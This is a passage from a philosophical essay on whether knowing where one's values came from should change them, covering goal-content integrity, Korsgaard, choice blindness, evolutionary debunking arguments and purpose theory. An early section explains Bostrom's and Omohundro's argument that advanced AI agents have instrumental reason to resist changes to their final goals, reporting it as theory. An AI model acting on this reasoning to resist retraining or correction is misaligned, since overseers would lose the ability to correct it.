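An agent is indifferent to the origin of its values if it doesn't treat their history in itself as a reason. This indifference is compatible with the change of forecast but not with the daughter's loyalty to her grandmother. Under the model, an agent makes no error in wanting its values to have a respectable history, or in not caring whether they do.

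The derivation assumes that learning the history leaves the utility function unchanged, but people's values are less stable than that. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some people who thought slavery was no concern of theirs came to think it mattered, and that others have finished a book or a film with different principles. The story of the shop could likewise weaken the daughter's honesty without giving her any reason to be less honest. In the model, this would be a change in what she wants, and we can still use the model to work out whether she would have agreed to the change beforehand.

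### A pill that changes values

Suppose a pill would remove the daughter's concern for honesty for a year, during which forty customers will overpay. Each customer has a 25% chance of finding out if she keeps the money. After taking the pill, she would keep every overpayment and value each at 5, for a total of 200. But she has to decide before taking it, and by her present values each overpayment she kept would be worth 5 − 10 = −5, for a total of −200. If she refuses the pill, she will return the money each time, which is worth 0, so she refuses.

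The person selling the pill might also tell the agent that her honesty was only ever a sales technique. Unless this changes her forecasts or bears on something she cares about, the total is still −200.

Bostrom generalizes the argument. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has an instrumental reason now to prevent changes to them. He calls this "goal-content integrity". Stephen Omohundro, whose earlier papers on the subject Bostrom calls pioneering, had argued that advanced AI systems are likely to have "basic drives", meaning tendencies they will show unless something counteracts them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. For example, people usually have a good instrumental reason to fill in their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

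The argument covers only final goals, since an agent will readily change its means when it learns something new. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that might have an impulse towards curiosity because it leads to useful information. If the AI later learns what the impulse is for, can work out directly which information is worth having, and feels no fondness for being curious, it may remove the impulse. A person who loves being curious could learn what curiosity is for and not want to change.

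Other considerations can also outweigh an instrumental reason. The daughter would take the pill for a payment worth more than 200 to her. Bostrom describes several situations in which an agent might deliberately change its own final goals. It might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify the change, so that they would trust it in a deal. It might want to satisfy other people's preferences about its goals. If part of its utility function takes up a lot of memory and hardly ever matters, it might delete that part. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

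This last possibility is one way a value's history could matter to an agent. A person could want to be free of any value that somebody gave her in order to exploit her. If she discovered one, she would have a reason to drop it. That reason would still come from something she wants, as it did in the case of the grandmother.

Bostrom concedes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what their values are. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake once it arrives. So the argument fits an ideal agent better than it fits most people. It also works just as well for bad values. The man who despises his neighbours would refuse a pill that cured his contempt, and could defend his refusal with the same reasoning as the daughter.

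### Korsgaard's test

For Korsgaard, whether someone can keep a value after learning what explains it matters more in ethics than with ice cream. People who like ice cream don't usually think they are obliged to eat it, but moral standards impose obligations, and most of us will sooner or later face a hard one, such as giving up what makes life sweet or even life itself. A person facing such an obligation will ask why she should meet it, and Korsgaard thinks she is right to ask. She needs an account of rightness that she can accept without losing her conviction. Philosophers call this kind of requirement a transparency condition.

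Korsgaard illustrates the test in the book version of *The Sources of Normativity*, in a passage that the blog post *Normativity and Motivation* (2017) quotes at length. She asks us to suppose that right actions are those that help to preserve the species, and that human beings have therefore evolved deep instincts to do what is right. She grants that this theory, if proven, would explain moral motives very well. The instincts would be as powerful as the sexual drive or the urge to protect one's children, which can lead people to ruin their own happiness.

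Korsgaard then asks whether someone who believed the theory would find it adequate when they had to act on it. Suppose you are hiding Jews in your house and Nazis are at the door. You feel you must risk death rather than give the Jews away, but you believe this feeling comes from an instinct for preserving the species. Korsgaard imagines you wondering why you should risk death to preserve the species that produced the Nazis. She concludes that the theory may explain what you do but does not justify it from your own point of view.

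Biologists would not accept the theory as it stands, since selection doesn't generally favor traits because they preserve the species. *The Gift We Give to Tomorrow* notes that a species can even evolve to extinction if the winning genes spread at its expense. But Korsgaard only needs to suppose that the theory is true.

A more serious difficulty is that you are hiding these people because the men at the door will murder them, not to preserve the species. The instinct's function differs from your motive, so you seem to have no reason to ask whether a species that produced the Nazis is worth preserving. Someone who took Yudkowsky's side could accept the whole evolutionary explanation and still hide them.

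Korsgaard has a good answer to this. The theory in her example describes an origin, but it also claims that preserving the species is what *makes* an action right. An agent who believed that claim could no longer treat the danger to her guests as decisive. If she rejects the claim and accepts only the evolutionary history, the example is much less damaging. She can still ask why their danger should outweigh her own life, but she could have asked that before she heard of evolution.

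### Irrationality or a loss of motivation

If the woman at the door comes to believe the theory and no longer feels obliged to protect her guests, she has lost a motive, but it is less clear that she has been irrational.

Under the expected-utility model, she has made no mistake in reasoning if her beliefs are sound and she acts on what she now wants. Before she heard the theory, she would have refused to let it change her in this way, just as the daughter refuses the pill. But another woman who heard the same theory and kept protecting her guests would have made no mistake either, so we can't tell from the model alone which of them responded better.

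Korsgaard is mainly concerned with the theory, not with whether the woman is rational. The woman asked what justifies the claim on her, and the theory only explained her feelings. If she loses her commitment as a result, that is a sign that the theory didn't justify the claim. *Normativity and Motivation* instead takes the test to require that an adequate theory explain what makes moral instincts strong enough for people to act on them. But the evolutionary theory in Korsgaard's example already does that. A woman with an irresistible instinct to protect her guests could still wonder, as she risked her life, whether she really had to.

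The distinction between strength and authority also limits what the woman can conclude from her change of heart. Korsgaard argues that if obligations got their authority from the strength of our sympathy, people without sympathy would have no obligations and could do no wrong. By the same reasoning, if the woman had a duty to her guests, she can't get rid of it simply by ceasing to feel it. She needs another argument to show that she no longer has it.

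Moral realists think that she still has the duty. Samuel Clarke and Richard Price in the eighteenth century, and H. A. Prichard in the early twentieth, held that some actions are simply obligatory. Prichard thought it made no sense to ask why one should be moral, because the answer "it is your duty" assumes that one should be, and the answer "it will make you happy" gives the wrong kind of reason. On this view, no discovery about instincts could cancel the obligation. Korsgaard objects that realism comforts only people who are already confident. If someone facing death doubts that she really must accept it, being told that she must doesn't help her.

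Korsgaard attributes another approach, which she calls "reflective endorsement", to Hume, Mill and Bernard Williams. Its defenders first explain why human beings have moral feelings and then ask whether, all things considered, we have reason to follow them. This is close to Yudkowsky's way of judging values by other values, but a value has to meet more than its own standard. After learning about the shop, the daughter could use this approach to ask whether honesty is good for her and for the people she deals with. She would start from her parents' motives, but they wouldn't settle the question.

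Korsgaard prefers a fourth answer, which she takes from Immanuel Kant. She thinks people's ability to reflect on their own actions gives them a kind of authority over themselves, and that this authority makes moral claims binding. She can therefore accept an unflattering story about where morality came from. In a later lecture, she draws on Friedrich Nietzsche and Sigmund Freud to speculate that moral motivation may have begun when our ancestors turned their instincts for dominance on themselves. If the authority of morality comes from reflection, someone could learn about this origin and still have a reason to be moral. Her test excludes theories that offer a history of morality where a person needs a justification for it.

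Korsgaard and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about origins than about what the woman needs in order to keep the door shut. Neither thinks she needs her love of other people to have had a noble origin. Yudkowsky thinks it is enough that she cares about the people in her house and knows what will happen to them, while Korsgaard thinks she also needs an answer to why she *must* act on that care when she may die for it.

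### When someone switches the answers

Although philosophers can imagine agents who know exactly where their values came from, real people may be wrong about what they valued even a few minutes ago.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles. The others rated statements about issues in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

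The questionnaire reversed some of the statements after participants had rated them. A slip of paper, lightly glued to the first page, carried the original statements. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, exposing versions with the opposite meaning while the ratings stayed in place. The experimenters then asked participants to read three of their answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three now expressed the opposite of the view they had originally given.

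Participants caught slightly less than half of the switches, even counting those they reported only afterwards, and about 69% of participants missed at least one. Many also gave reasons for opinions they had never expressed. Three raters assessed the recorded explanations without knowing the original answers. By their judgement, 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once.

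Indifference doesn't fully explain why people missed the switches. A switch only mattered if the opinion was some way from neutral, and the missed switches moved people's answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People were more likely to notice a switch when they agreed or disagreed more strongly with the statement, but they still missed nearly a third of the switches on answers at the very end of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong in general did no better than the rest.

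Psychologists call this choice blindness, and it also occurs outside moral judgments. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. On 3 of 15 trials, the experimenters handed them the face they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and some praised features that only the wrong face had. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people can come to like the rejected option more after the swap.

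These results are a reason to be careful with the daughter's account of herself. If she says that she has always been honest because strangers deserve fair treatment, she may have worked out that reason while answering. It may still be a good reason. The people in the park also had some good arguments, which is partly why they convinced themselves.

Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that the original opinions weren't real, because the issues were prominent and it would be odd if half the population had no opinions about them. They suggest that people may be more open to changing their minds than they appear. They also think the results are awkward for theories on which moral judgement is mostly gut feeling, because if moral judgement worked that way, the reversed answers should have felt wrong.

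The experiment doesn't test indifference to origin, however, because the participants had a false belief about the origin. They thought they were defending an answer they had given, when it came from the experimenters' glue trick, and they learned this only when the experimenters explained it. Hall and colleagues say that people were surprised and curious, and that some of the new opinions might have lasted without the explanation. They measured who noticed the switches and how people argued, but they didn't measure which opinion people held after learning about the trick.

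To find out whether an evolutionary explanation weakens moral commitment, experimenters would have to give people a true account of the origin of a value they really hold. They could first measure how much money or time people will give up for honesty, then explain to some of them how honesty might have evolved and give the others an unrelated lesson of the same length. A week later, they could offer everyone the same choice again. If Korsgaard's prediction about explanations like Mandeville's extends to evolution, the people who heard the evolutionary explanation should have become less willing to give up money or time for honesty.

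A drop in honesty could have several explanations. People might have changed their estimate of how often cheats get caught, decided that they don't want their genes to control them, or simply lost a feeling. The experimenters could identify the first by asking people how likely cheats are to get caught. To tell the other two apart, they could ask the people who had become less honest whether they would like their old commitment back.

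## Judging whether an origin discredits a value

The daughter and the man whose father taught him to despise the neighbours can both know where their values came from, keep them and be consistent. But either of them might have learned something about that origin that counts against what they believe. Her parents needed customers, so they would probably have told her that cheating was wrong whether or not it was. If she believes it only because they told her, her belief looks poorly supported.

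### The genetic fallacy

People commit the genetic fallacy when they reject a claim because of its origin and ignore the reasons for it. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had an agonising skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing. Some have speculated that the disease explains his views on alienation. Even if it does, Kahane says, it would be absurd to doubt the views for that reason alone. Anyone who wants to refute Marx has to find a flaw in his arguments.

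Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought much the same about evolution and morality. Charles Darwin had written that if people were reared like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. The writer Frances Cobbe protested that this reduced conscience to a provincial prejudice. Sidgwick responded in an 1876 article that the theory of evolution has "little or no bearing upon ethics", as Lillehammer recounts in *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*. Sidgwick argued that all our faculties developed over a long time, including our ability to do higher mathematics. If that were enough to discredit a faculty, we couldn't trust any of them, and we would have no grounds for believing in evolution either.

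Lillehammer thinks this misses the point of the bee example. The worry is that our moral beliefs could easily have been very different, not that they took a long time to develop. Creatures that evolved in other conditions would probably still need to get simple arithmetic right, but they might not need to disapprove of killing their brothers.

Sidgwick could answer that we grasp some moral axioms directly through reason, for instance that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. Bees that failed to see this would be making the same kind of mistake as bees that failed to see a theorem. But he also held as an axiom that people should pursue their own good, and he never found a way to reconcile the two axioms when they conflict. He admitted that we would then have to decide by non-rational impulse, and Darwin's example gives us reason to doubt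 such impulses.

### What a debunking argument has to show

Kahane agrees that everything we believe has a cause and that having one is no defect. But if someone decides what to believe by tossing a coin, her belief is unjustified, because the toss has no connection with the truth. He calls a process of this kind "off track" and sets out the general form of a debunking argument:

1. Causal premise: a certain process explains why a person believes something.
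2. Epistemic premise: that process does not track the truth.
3. Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

A debunking argument challenges a belief without showing that it is false. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, distinguishes two kinds of "defeater", meaning a reason to give up a belief one was otherwise entitled to hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite. An undercutting defeater, the kind that debunking arguments supply, only casts doubt on the grounds for the belief. For example, if we discover that someone doctored the evidence for a hypothesis, we lose that evidence, but the hypothesis may still be true.

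The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because Kahane requires the off-track process to exclude any influence that tracks the truth. If Albert Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but this is no objection to relativity. Similarly, Marx's disease might only have drawn his attention to alienation, or it might have started him on a belief for which he later found good reasons.

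The daughter may have found good reasons too. Suppose that at sixteen she saw a customer go home without bread because another shop had cheated him, and that this is why she now thinks cheating is wrong. Her parents' motives then explain how she first came to believe this, but not why she still does. But if she would have accepted any argument for honesty, however weak, she is only rationalising. She may find it hard to tell whether she is, given how readily people in the choice-blindness experiment defended opinions they had never held.

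The origin of a value matters most when the person who holds it has no further reasons to give for it. Kahane's example is the belief that pain is bad in itself, which seems to rest on intuition alone, so discrediting the intuition would leave the belief without support.

### Putting numbers on an upbringing

Probability theory makes the epistemic premise more exact. Let *W* stand for "cheating is wrong" and *C* for "the daughter is convinced that cheating is wrong". Bayes' theorem tells her how much confidence in *W* her conviction supports:

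P(W | C) = P(C | W) × P(W) ÷ [P(C | W) × P(W) + P(C | not W) × P(not W)]

Suppose that she would give *W* a probability of 0.5 without counting her conviction as evidence, and that an upbringing like hers produces the conviction with probability 0.9 whether or not cheating is wrong. The probability of *W* given her conviction is then 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.5. Her conviction is no evidence, so her confidence should stay at 0.5.

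If an upbringing like hers produces the conviction with probability 0.9 when cheating is wrong and 0.3 when it isn't, the probability of *W* given her conviction is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. Her conviction now supports *W*. Only the ratio between the first two probabilities matters, so 0.3 and 0.1 would also give 0.75.

If the figures were 0.3 when cheating is wrong and 0.9 when it isn't, her confidence should fall to 0.25. Lillehammer notes that Sidgwick later accepted that an origin could discredit a seemingly self-evident belief, but only if experience shows that such origins are more likely to produce false beliefs than true ones. The debunker doesn't need to show that much, because if an upbringing produces the conviction equally often whether or not cheating is wrong, the conviction is no evidence that it is wrong.

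The argument doesn't weaken other evidence. If the daughter has separate reasons that would by themselves bring her confidence to 0.8, an off-track upbringing leaves it at 0.8.

Her upbringing may also have been at least partly on track. Cheats lose customers because customers mind being worse off. If making people worse off is also what makes cheating wrong, her parents were responding to something morally important, even though they were thinking only about trade. A harmless trick would have lost them fewer customers, so they would have had less reason to forbid it. The connection is loose, however, because a harm that customers never noticed wouldn't have cost the shop anything. The argument also relies on the premise that harm to customers matters, which someone trying to debunk every moral belief would not grant.

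### Beliefs that depend on where one grew up

The daughter might have believed something else if she had been born into another family. Many people notice the same about their own moral or religious views. Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher, suggests that we may think as we do about abortion and euthanasia because we grew up in a society that Christianity dominated for two thousand years. Kahane points out that Friedrich Nietzsche would have called Singer's own utilitarianism a leftover of Christianity.

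A belief isn't discredited just because a different childhood would have led to a different one. Someone who never went to school might not know that the Earth goes round the Sun, but that gives a person who did go no reason to doubt it. Lillehammer separates two worries. The first is that we would have had different moral beliefs if our circumstances had been different and the moral facts the same. The second is that we would have kept our moral beliefs even if they had been mistaken. The schoolchild's belief about the Sun is open to the first worry but much less to the second, because schools would probably teach something else if astronomers had found something else.

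Mogensen nevertheless thinks contingency is the better basis for an evolutionary debunking argument. He compares morality to a whale's tail. Whales have horizontal tails because they descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down, not because a horizontal tail suits the sea better than a fish's vertical one. He argues that if our moral outlook also reflects accidents of ancestry, that can undermine it. He connects this problem to the question of what to believe when others disagree.

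Suppose the daughter meets a trader, as thoughtful as she is, whose family taught him that outwitting strangers is a fair part of trade. She needs a reason to trust her upbringing over his, other than that it was hers. They may turn out not to disagree, if everyone in his market expects tricks and nobody in hers does. But if they know the same facts and still disagree, it is hard to see why she should be as confident as she was before they met.

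### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, extends this kind of argument to everything people value. She argues against realism about value, the view that some truths about what is good, or about what we have reason to do, hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. She counts both desires and judgements of approval and disapproval as evaluative attitudes.

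Street starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A creature that saw danger to its life as a reason to go ahead, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few descendants. People in very different cultures tend to think that survival is worth having, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Hardly anyone holds the opposite views. Street thinks selection influenced these judgements indirectly, by shaping simpler tendencies, such as the pull a chimpanzee feels towards protecting its young, which in turn shaped the judgements people express in words. She admits that the details are speculative, and her argument assumes that something like this is true.

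A realist then has to say whether the selection that shaped our values had any relation to the independent truths about value.

Suppose the realist says that natural selection had no relation to the truth about what is valuable. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which could arrive only by luck. There are so many possible systems of values that the one selection gave us would almost certainly be mostly wrong.

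The realist may reply that people can reflect on their values and correct them. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal. But she argues that we always assess some evaluative judgements by means of others, so if natural selection distorted all of them, we are correcting distorted judgements by relying on other distorted judgements. Yudkowsky also observes that we judge values by other values, but he finds this harmless because he doesn't suppose that our values must match anything outside them.

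If the realist says instead that selection and the truth about value were related, Street thinks the relation must be that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise that truth. She calls this the tracking account. Derek Parfit once suggested that human beings might have been selected for their ability to respond to reasons, as giraffes were for their long necks. Street points out that the tracking account is a scientific hypothesis, so it has to compete with others.

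She thinks a better hypothesis is that evaluative judgements linked our ancestors' circumstances to useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. People who thought that a favour was a reason to return it got more help, whether or not the judgement was true. Street calls this the adaptive link account and gives three reasons for preferring it:

- It is simpler, because it doesn't need independent evaluative truths as well as the responses.
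- It is clearer. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but nobody has explained how failing to notice an independent truth about value would harm it.
- It explains more. People have a deep tendency to favour their own group over outsiders, which many of us now think is a mistake. The tendency makes sense if it helped our ancestors to reproduce, but not if they were detecting a truth.

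So the realist has to accept either that our values are probably mostly wrong or that a poor scientific hypothesis is correct. Street adds that the argument doesn't depend on evolution. It would work with any cause that influenced our values widely enough, as long as the best account of that cause didn't appeal to independent truths about value.

### How realists reply

Some realists hold that facts about value are natural facts. If wrongness is a kind of harmfulness, our ancestors could have noticed it as they noticed fires. Street asks how we know that wrongness is a kind of harmfulness and not some other natural fact. These realists work this out from their existing moral judgements, so the dilemma also applies to those judgements.

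Others suggest that our grasp of moral truth is a by-product of some other ability, as our capacity for astrophysics is. Street answers that a specialised ability is unlikely to appear by accident, and that nobody would believe the human eye did. Her comparison is less convincing if moral thinking needs only the general reasoning that also makes astrophysics possible. But astronomers reason from observations, and the realist still has to explain why our first moral premises were any good.

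Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists must explain why our normative beliefs match the independent truths. His explanation involves a third factor, which accounts for the match although neither side causes the other. Two clocks may agree because the same person set both. In Enoch's explanation, survival plays the part of that person:

1. Selection gave us beliefs that helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, including the belief that survival is good.
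2. Survival is in fact at least somewhat good.
3. So some of the beliefs that selection gave us are true, and we can reason from them to others, even though selection never responded to goodness.

Street rejects such replies because they assume a value judgement, and she has called value judgements into question. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova thinks these replies do look suspicious at first, especially Ronald Dworkin's suggestion that we could just count ourselves lucky that our evolved beliefs are true.

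The earlier arithmetic explains the suspicion. If survival were worthless, selection would still have led us to believe that it was good, and we would find Enoch's second step just as obvious, so the belief is no evidence for that step. Still, Enoch has shown that a realist who already holds ordinary values doesn't have to accept a miraculous coincidence. This is an answer to the charge that realism can't explain the match, although it won't persuade anyone who has given up those values.

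### Street's conclusion that value depends on attitudes

Street herself gives up realism rather than conclude that our values are mostly wrong. In her view, nothing was valuable until living things began to value, and they did so because creatures who valued certain things tended to survive. Since what is valuable depends on what creatures value, it is no surprise that selection pushed us towards judgements we now count as true.

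On this view, people can still make mistakes. Under constructivism, one version that Street describes, a judgement about someone's reasons is true if she would make it after testing all her judgements against one another. A man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if his view wouldn't survive that test. The daughter's belief about cheating would be true about her own reasons if it survived testing against her other judgements.

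But this test, like the earlier test of consistency, might not correct the man who despises his neighbours. Realists think he would still be wrong, and many people share that intuition. Street has to say that nothing independent of everyone's attitudes makes him wrong.

Pain is the hardest case for her, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. She answers with a smaller dilemma. Suppose a sensation can be pain even if the person who has it doesn't mind it. If a drug makes a patient enjoy the sensation in his broken leg, it is implausible that the sensation itself still gives him a reason to stop it. If instead a sensation counts as pain only when the person is averse to it, then its badness depends partly on that person's attitude.

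A realist can accept that last point and keep most of her view. Even if the sufferer's aversion is part of what pain is, it could still be true that we have a reason to help him, whatever the rest of us feel about it.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Vavova's objection concerns Street's standard for a good reason. Street compares evolution to a careless hypnotist. If we learn that a hypnotist planted a belief about American presidents in us, we have no reason to think it is true, whereas a history teacher would at least have been trying to teach us the truth. Vavova takes this comparison to rest on the principle that you can't rationally keep a belief if you have no good reason to think it is true. This principle rules out replies like Enoch's only if a "good" reason has to be independent of all the beliefs in question.

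Vavova applies this principle to perception. We can test our eyes against our ears, but if we set aside everything we have learned through the senses, we have nothing left to test the senses as a whole. The principle would therefore make all our beliefs about the world irrational, including our belief in evolution. It would also make the appeal to evolution unnecessary, because a sceptic can demand independent reasons for any belief without mentioning evolution.

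A debunker can argue that our values seem less trustworthy than our senses because, in the scientific account of how eyes evolved, they helped animals detect real predators, while Street's account of how values evolved never mentions real value. But scientists used their senses to arrive at the account of the eye, so the debunker is relying on the senses to defend the senses while refusing to let Enoch defend values in the same way.

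The debunker could drop the principle and argue that evolution gives us positive reason to think our values are mistaken. Vavova thinks the evolutionary facts can't show this either. One difficulty is that we can't tell whether selection led us away from the moral truth without some idea of what that truth is, just as a sailor with no idea where Bermuda is can't tell whether the wind has blown her away from it. Street would reply that there are so many possible values that selection is unlikely to have led us to the true ones. But to reach that conclusion, she has to treat "purple things are a reason to scream" as about as likely to be true as "pain is bad", and few people would do that unless they were defending a theory.

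Global arguments are therefore weaker than they appear, and Kahane thinks more selective ones are hard to keep selective. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone in front of it to save the five. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, suggests that natural selection gave us a strong reaction against close-range violence, which existed long before anyone could kill by pulling a lever. Singer takes this as a reason to distrust the reaction and favour an impartial concern for everyone's welfare.

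Kahane replies that selection also explains why we care about other people at all. He imagines a man who spends his life counting the blades of grass in his own garden. Someone tells the man that his garden isn't special and that he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting more of it doesn't help. Similarly, if evolution discredits our concern for those close to us, extending that concern to everyone won't restore its credibility. Kahane concludes that if evolutionary debunking works at all, it will change our values far more than Singer expects. Dale and Saad argue that anyone choosing human values as a standard for artificial intelligence must also address these arguments, since even an unsound one can affect how confident we should be in those values.

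### Believing that cheating is wrong and wanting not to cheat

A process can fail to track the truth only if there is some truth for it to track. Dale and Saad describe a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Someone who learns that she took the pill should stop relying on the belief, though it might still be true, since one species of baobab does grow wild there. If the pill had instead made her fond of baobabs, learning about it would give her nothing to correct, because fondness isn't a claim about the trees that could be false.

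The daughter may both believe that cheating is wrong and want not to cheat. If her upbringing didn't track the truth about cheating, that undercuts the belief. It doesn't undercut the desire in the same way, because a desire isn't true or false. Kahane argues that the debunking argument doesn't undercut the belief either if our deepest concerns are the source of value, as Street holds, because there is then nothing independent of those concerns for them to match.

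Her belief and her desire may be connected, however. In the case of the overpaying customer, with a 10% chance of discovery, keeping the money is worth 14 to her apart from honesty. Suppose she doesn't mind cheating as such but wants not to do wrong, with a weight of 20. While she is 75% sure that cheating is wrong, honesty has an expected weight of 0.75 × 20 = 15, and she returns the money. When she learns that her conviction was no evidence that cheating is wrong, she becomes only 50% sure, the expected weight falls to 10, and she keeps the money. Another woman who simply wants not to cheat, with a weight of 15, could lose the same belief and still return the money.

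The line between believing and wanting may not be sharp in practice. Street describes even simple wants as experiences of something as "called for", and such an experience might be mistaken. If wanting not to cheat is partly a matter of cheating seeming bad, the debunker can question whether that impression is reliable. But it would take a further argument to show that every desire works this way, and a fondness for baobabs doesn't seem to.

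### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt tried to criticise desires without treating them as true or false. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he asked what would happen to a desire if the person repeatedly and vividly called to mind the facts that bear on it, without anyone praising, blaming or persuading her. He called this process "cognitive psychotherapy". A desire is rational if it would survive the process and irrational if it would not. As Velleman (1988) explains, the information she considers must be both available and relevant, and Brandt defines these terms in special ways.

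That information can include the desire's history. A man might want to avoid all dogs because one knocked him over when he was three. If his aversion would fade when he thought vividly about that afternoon and the many friendly dogs he has met since, it is irrational by Brandt's standard. The daughter could likewise picture her parents at the till, explaining to each other why the child must learn not to cheat. If picturing this often enough would end her wish to be honest, that wish is also irrational.

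*Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that Brandt's exercise confuses a psychological process with reasoning. The exercise weakens associations from childhood, so at best it separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones, and a healthy desire isn't the same as a rational one. Brandt could reply that his method is better than changing desires with a pill because it uses only true information. But true information can change a desire without giving any reason to change it. Someone who pictured digestion in enough detail might lose her appetite, and it would be odd to say that her desire for dinner had been irrational.

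The test also passes desires that seem to deserve criticism. The man who despises his neighbours may have learned his contempt so thoroughly that no amount of thinking about the fence would shift it. The test would then count his contempt as rational simply because it is stubborn, while a milder contempt that gave way to the same thinking would count as irrational.

Brandt's definitions have problems too. He counts a fact as relevant if thinking about it would affect the desire, so we can't identify the relevant facts before we know their effects. It is also unclear how vivid the thinking has to be. A film of her parents' conversation might move the daughter when a page about the family shop would not, and the facts themselves don't determine which she ought to use.

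Hubin describes a woman who has so often enjoyed a cool drink after turning on a tap that she now wants to turn on taps for no further reason. Hubin, like Schmidtz, holds that the history of such a desire doesn't make it instrumental. Brandt has to call her desire irrational if thinking about the drinks would rid her of it, and rational if it wouldn't. Yet in either case she isn't mistaken about taps, because she knows that turning one on won't always get her a drink, and she isn't doing it for that.

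Brandt's verdicts are most persuasive when a desire depends on a mistake about the facts. The man who avoids dogs probably expects them to knock him over, and thinking about friendly dogs may rightly make him less keen to avoid them. But this only corrects his expectation, just as learning that her parents had exaggerated the risk of discovery corrected the daughter's. Neither correction shows that anything is wrong with what the man or the daughter wants for its own sake.

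## Judging whether a value must serve the purpose that produced it

Even if nobody can debunk the daughter's belief that cheating is wrong, a critic could still object that she is misusing her honesty. Her parents taught it to her for the sake of a shop, so perhaps she ought to use it in the family's next business, or drop it if there isn't going to be one. Unlike a debunker, who doubts whether her belief is true, this critic thinks that her honesty has a purpose and that she owes it to someone or something to fulfil it.

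People have claimed that a value must serve the purpose that produced it, whether they trace that purpose to a maker, human nature or natural selection. The argument is different in each case.

### What a maker had in mind

The most ambitious version is the traditional religious view that God made human beings for a purpose, and that a person's life is meaningful if she fulfils it. Metz (2000), in *Could God's purpose be the source of life's meaning?*, calls this "purpose theory". It is attractive partly because it makes meaning more than the satisfaction of whatever desires someone happens to have. It doesn't imply that God exists, so an atheist could accept it and conclude that life is meaningless.

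Purpose theory is about what makes a life worthy of esteem. Swinburne (2016), in *The Meaning of Life*, gives a reason to think a maker's purpose can also create obligations. He argues that people owe most to those who have given them most. When parents tell a child to do the family shopping, she acquires a duty to do it. If God made everyone and keeps them alive, he has given far more than any parent, so his commands create much stronger obligations. Swinburne adds that anyone who harms a person also wrongs God, just as anyone who hurts a child also wrongs her loving parents. On this view, the daughter would owe correct change to God as well as to the customer.

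Kurt Baier attacked the religious view in his inaugural lecture at Canberra University College in 1957. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* traces much of the later philosophical writing on the subject to this lecture. Baier pointed out that saying a dog isn't a sheepdog or a watchdog doesn't insult it. But a guest at a garden party who asked a man in livery "What is your purpose?" would insult him by treating him as a gadget or a slave whose own aims hardly count. Baier thought the religious view treats everybody this way.

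Metz replies that whether God would wrong people by giving them a purpose depends on how he does it. Threatening them with eternal hell would be wrongful coercion, since no finite crime deserves an infinite punishment, but a believer can reject the doctrine of eternal hell. Offering heaven as a reward need not be exploitation. Offering a starving woman food in exchange for a kidney would be exploitative, but offering it in exchange for part-time work in a soup kitchen would be much less clearly so. God could also ask people to share his purpose instead of ordering them to. Metz imagines a father who tells his adult daughter that he brought her up so that there would be another good person on the planet, and that he hopes she will freely adopt this aim.

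This answers the charge of insult, but it gives up the claim that the maker has authority. The daughter can say no to her father, and if she does, she hasn't failed at anything unless she had some other reason to be good. Metz can accept that because he is defending a claim about meaning, but it is harder to accept for someone who wants the purpose to bind her.

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) points out that a craftsman knows what a paper-knife is for before he makes one. People who believe in a creator, he says, usually think God made human beings in the same way. Sartre denied that anyone had such a plan. He said people exist first and then define themselves by what they do. He also argued that there is no human nature because there is no God to conceive of it, but this doesn't follow, since wolves have a nature whether or not anybody planned them.

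Sartre's closing remark that God's existence would make no difference is more useful here. His discussion of Abraham helps to explain why. An angel commands Abraham to sacrifice his son, but Abraham must decide whether the voice is really an angel's. In the same way, a woman who learns what her maker wanted still has to decide what to do about it, which a paper-knife never has to do. Obeying without question would also be her decision.

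Thomas Nagel's essay "The Absurd" (1971) describes a case in which we discover that other creatures bred the human race for food. We would then know exactly what we were for, but Nagel says that this would not give our lives meaning, partly because we wouldn't know whether the breeders' own lives had any point, and partly because our role could matter to them without mattering to us.

Nagel's case extends to values. The breeders might also have given people a calm temperament because frightened animals make tough meat. Someone who found this out would have no reason to stay calm for the sake of the meat. She could still value being calm, because it is pleasant whoever else benefits from it, and she could still run away when the breeders came for her.

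### Whether a good maker changes the answer

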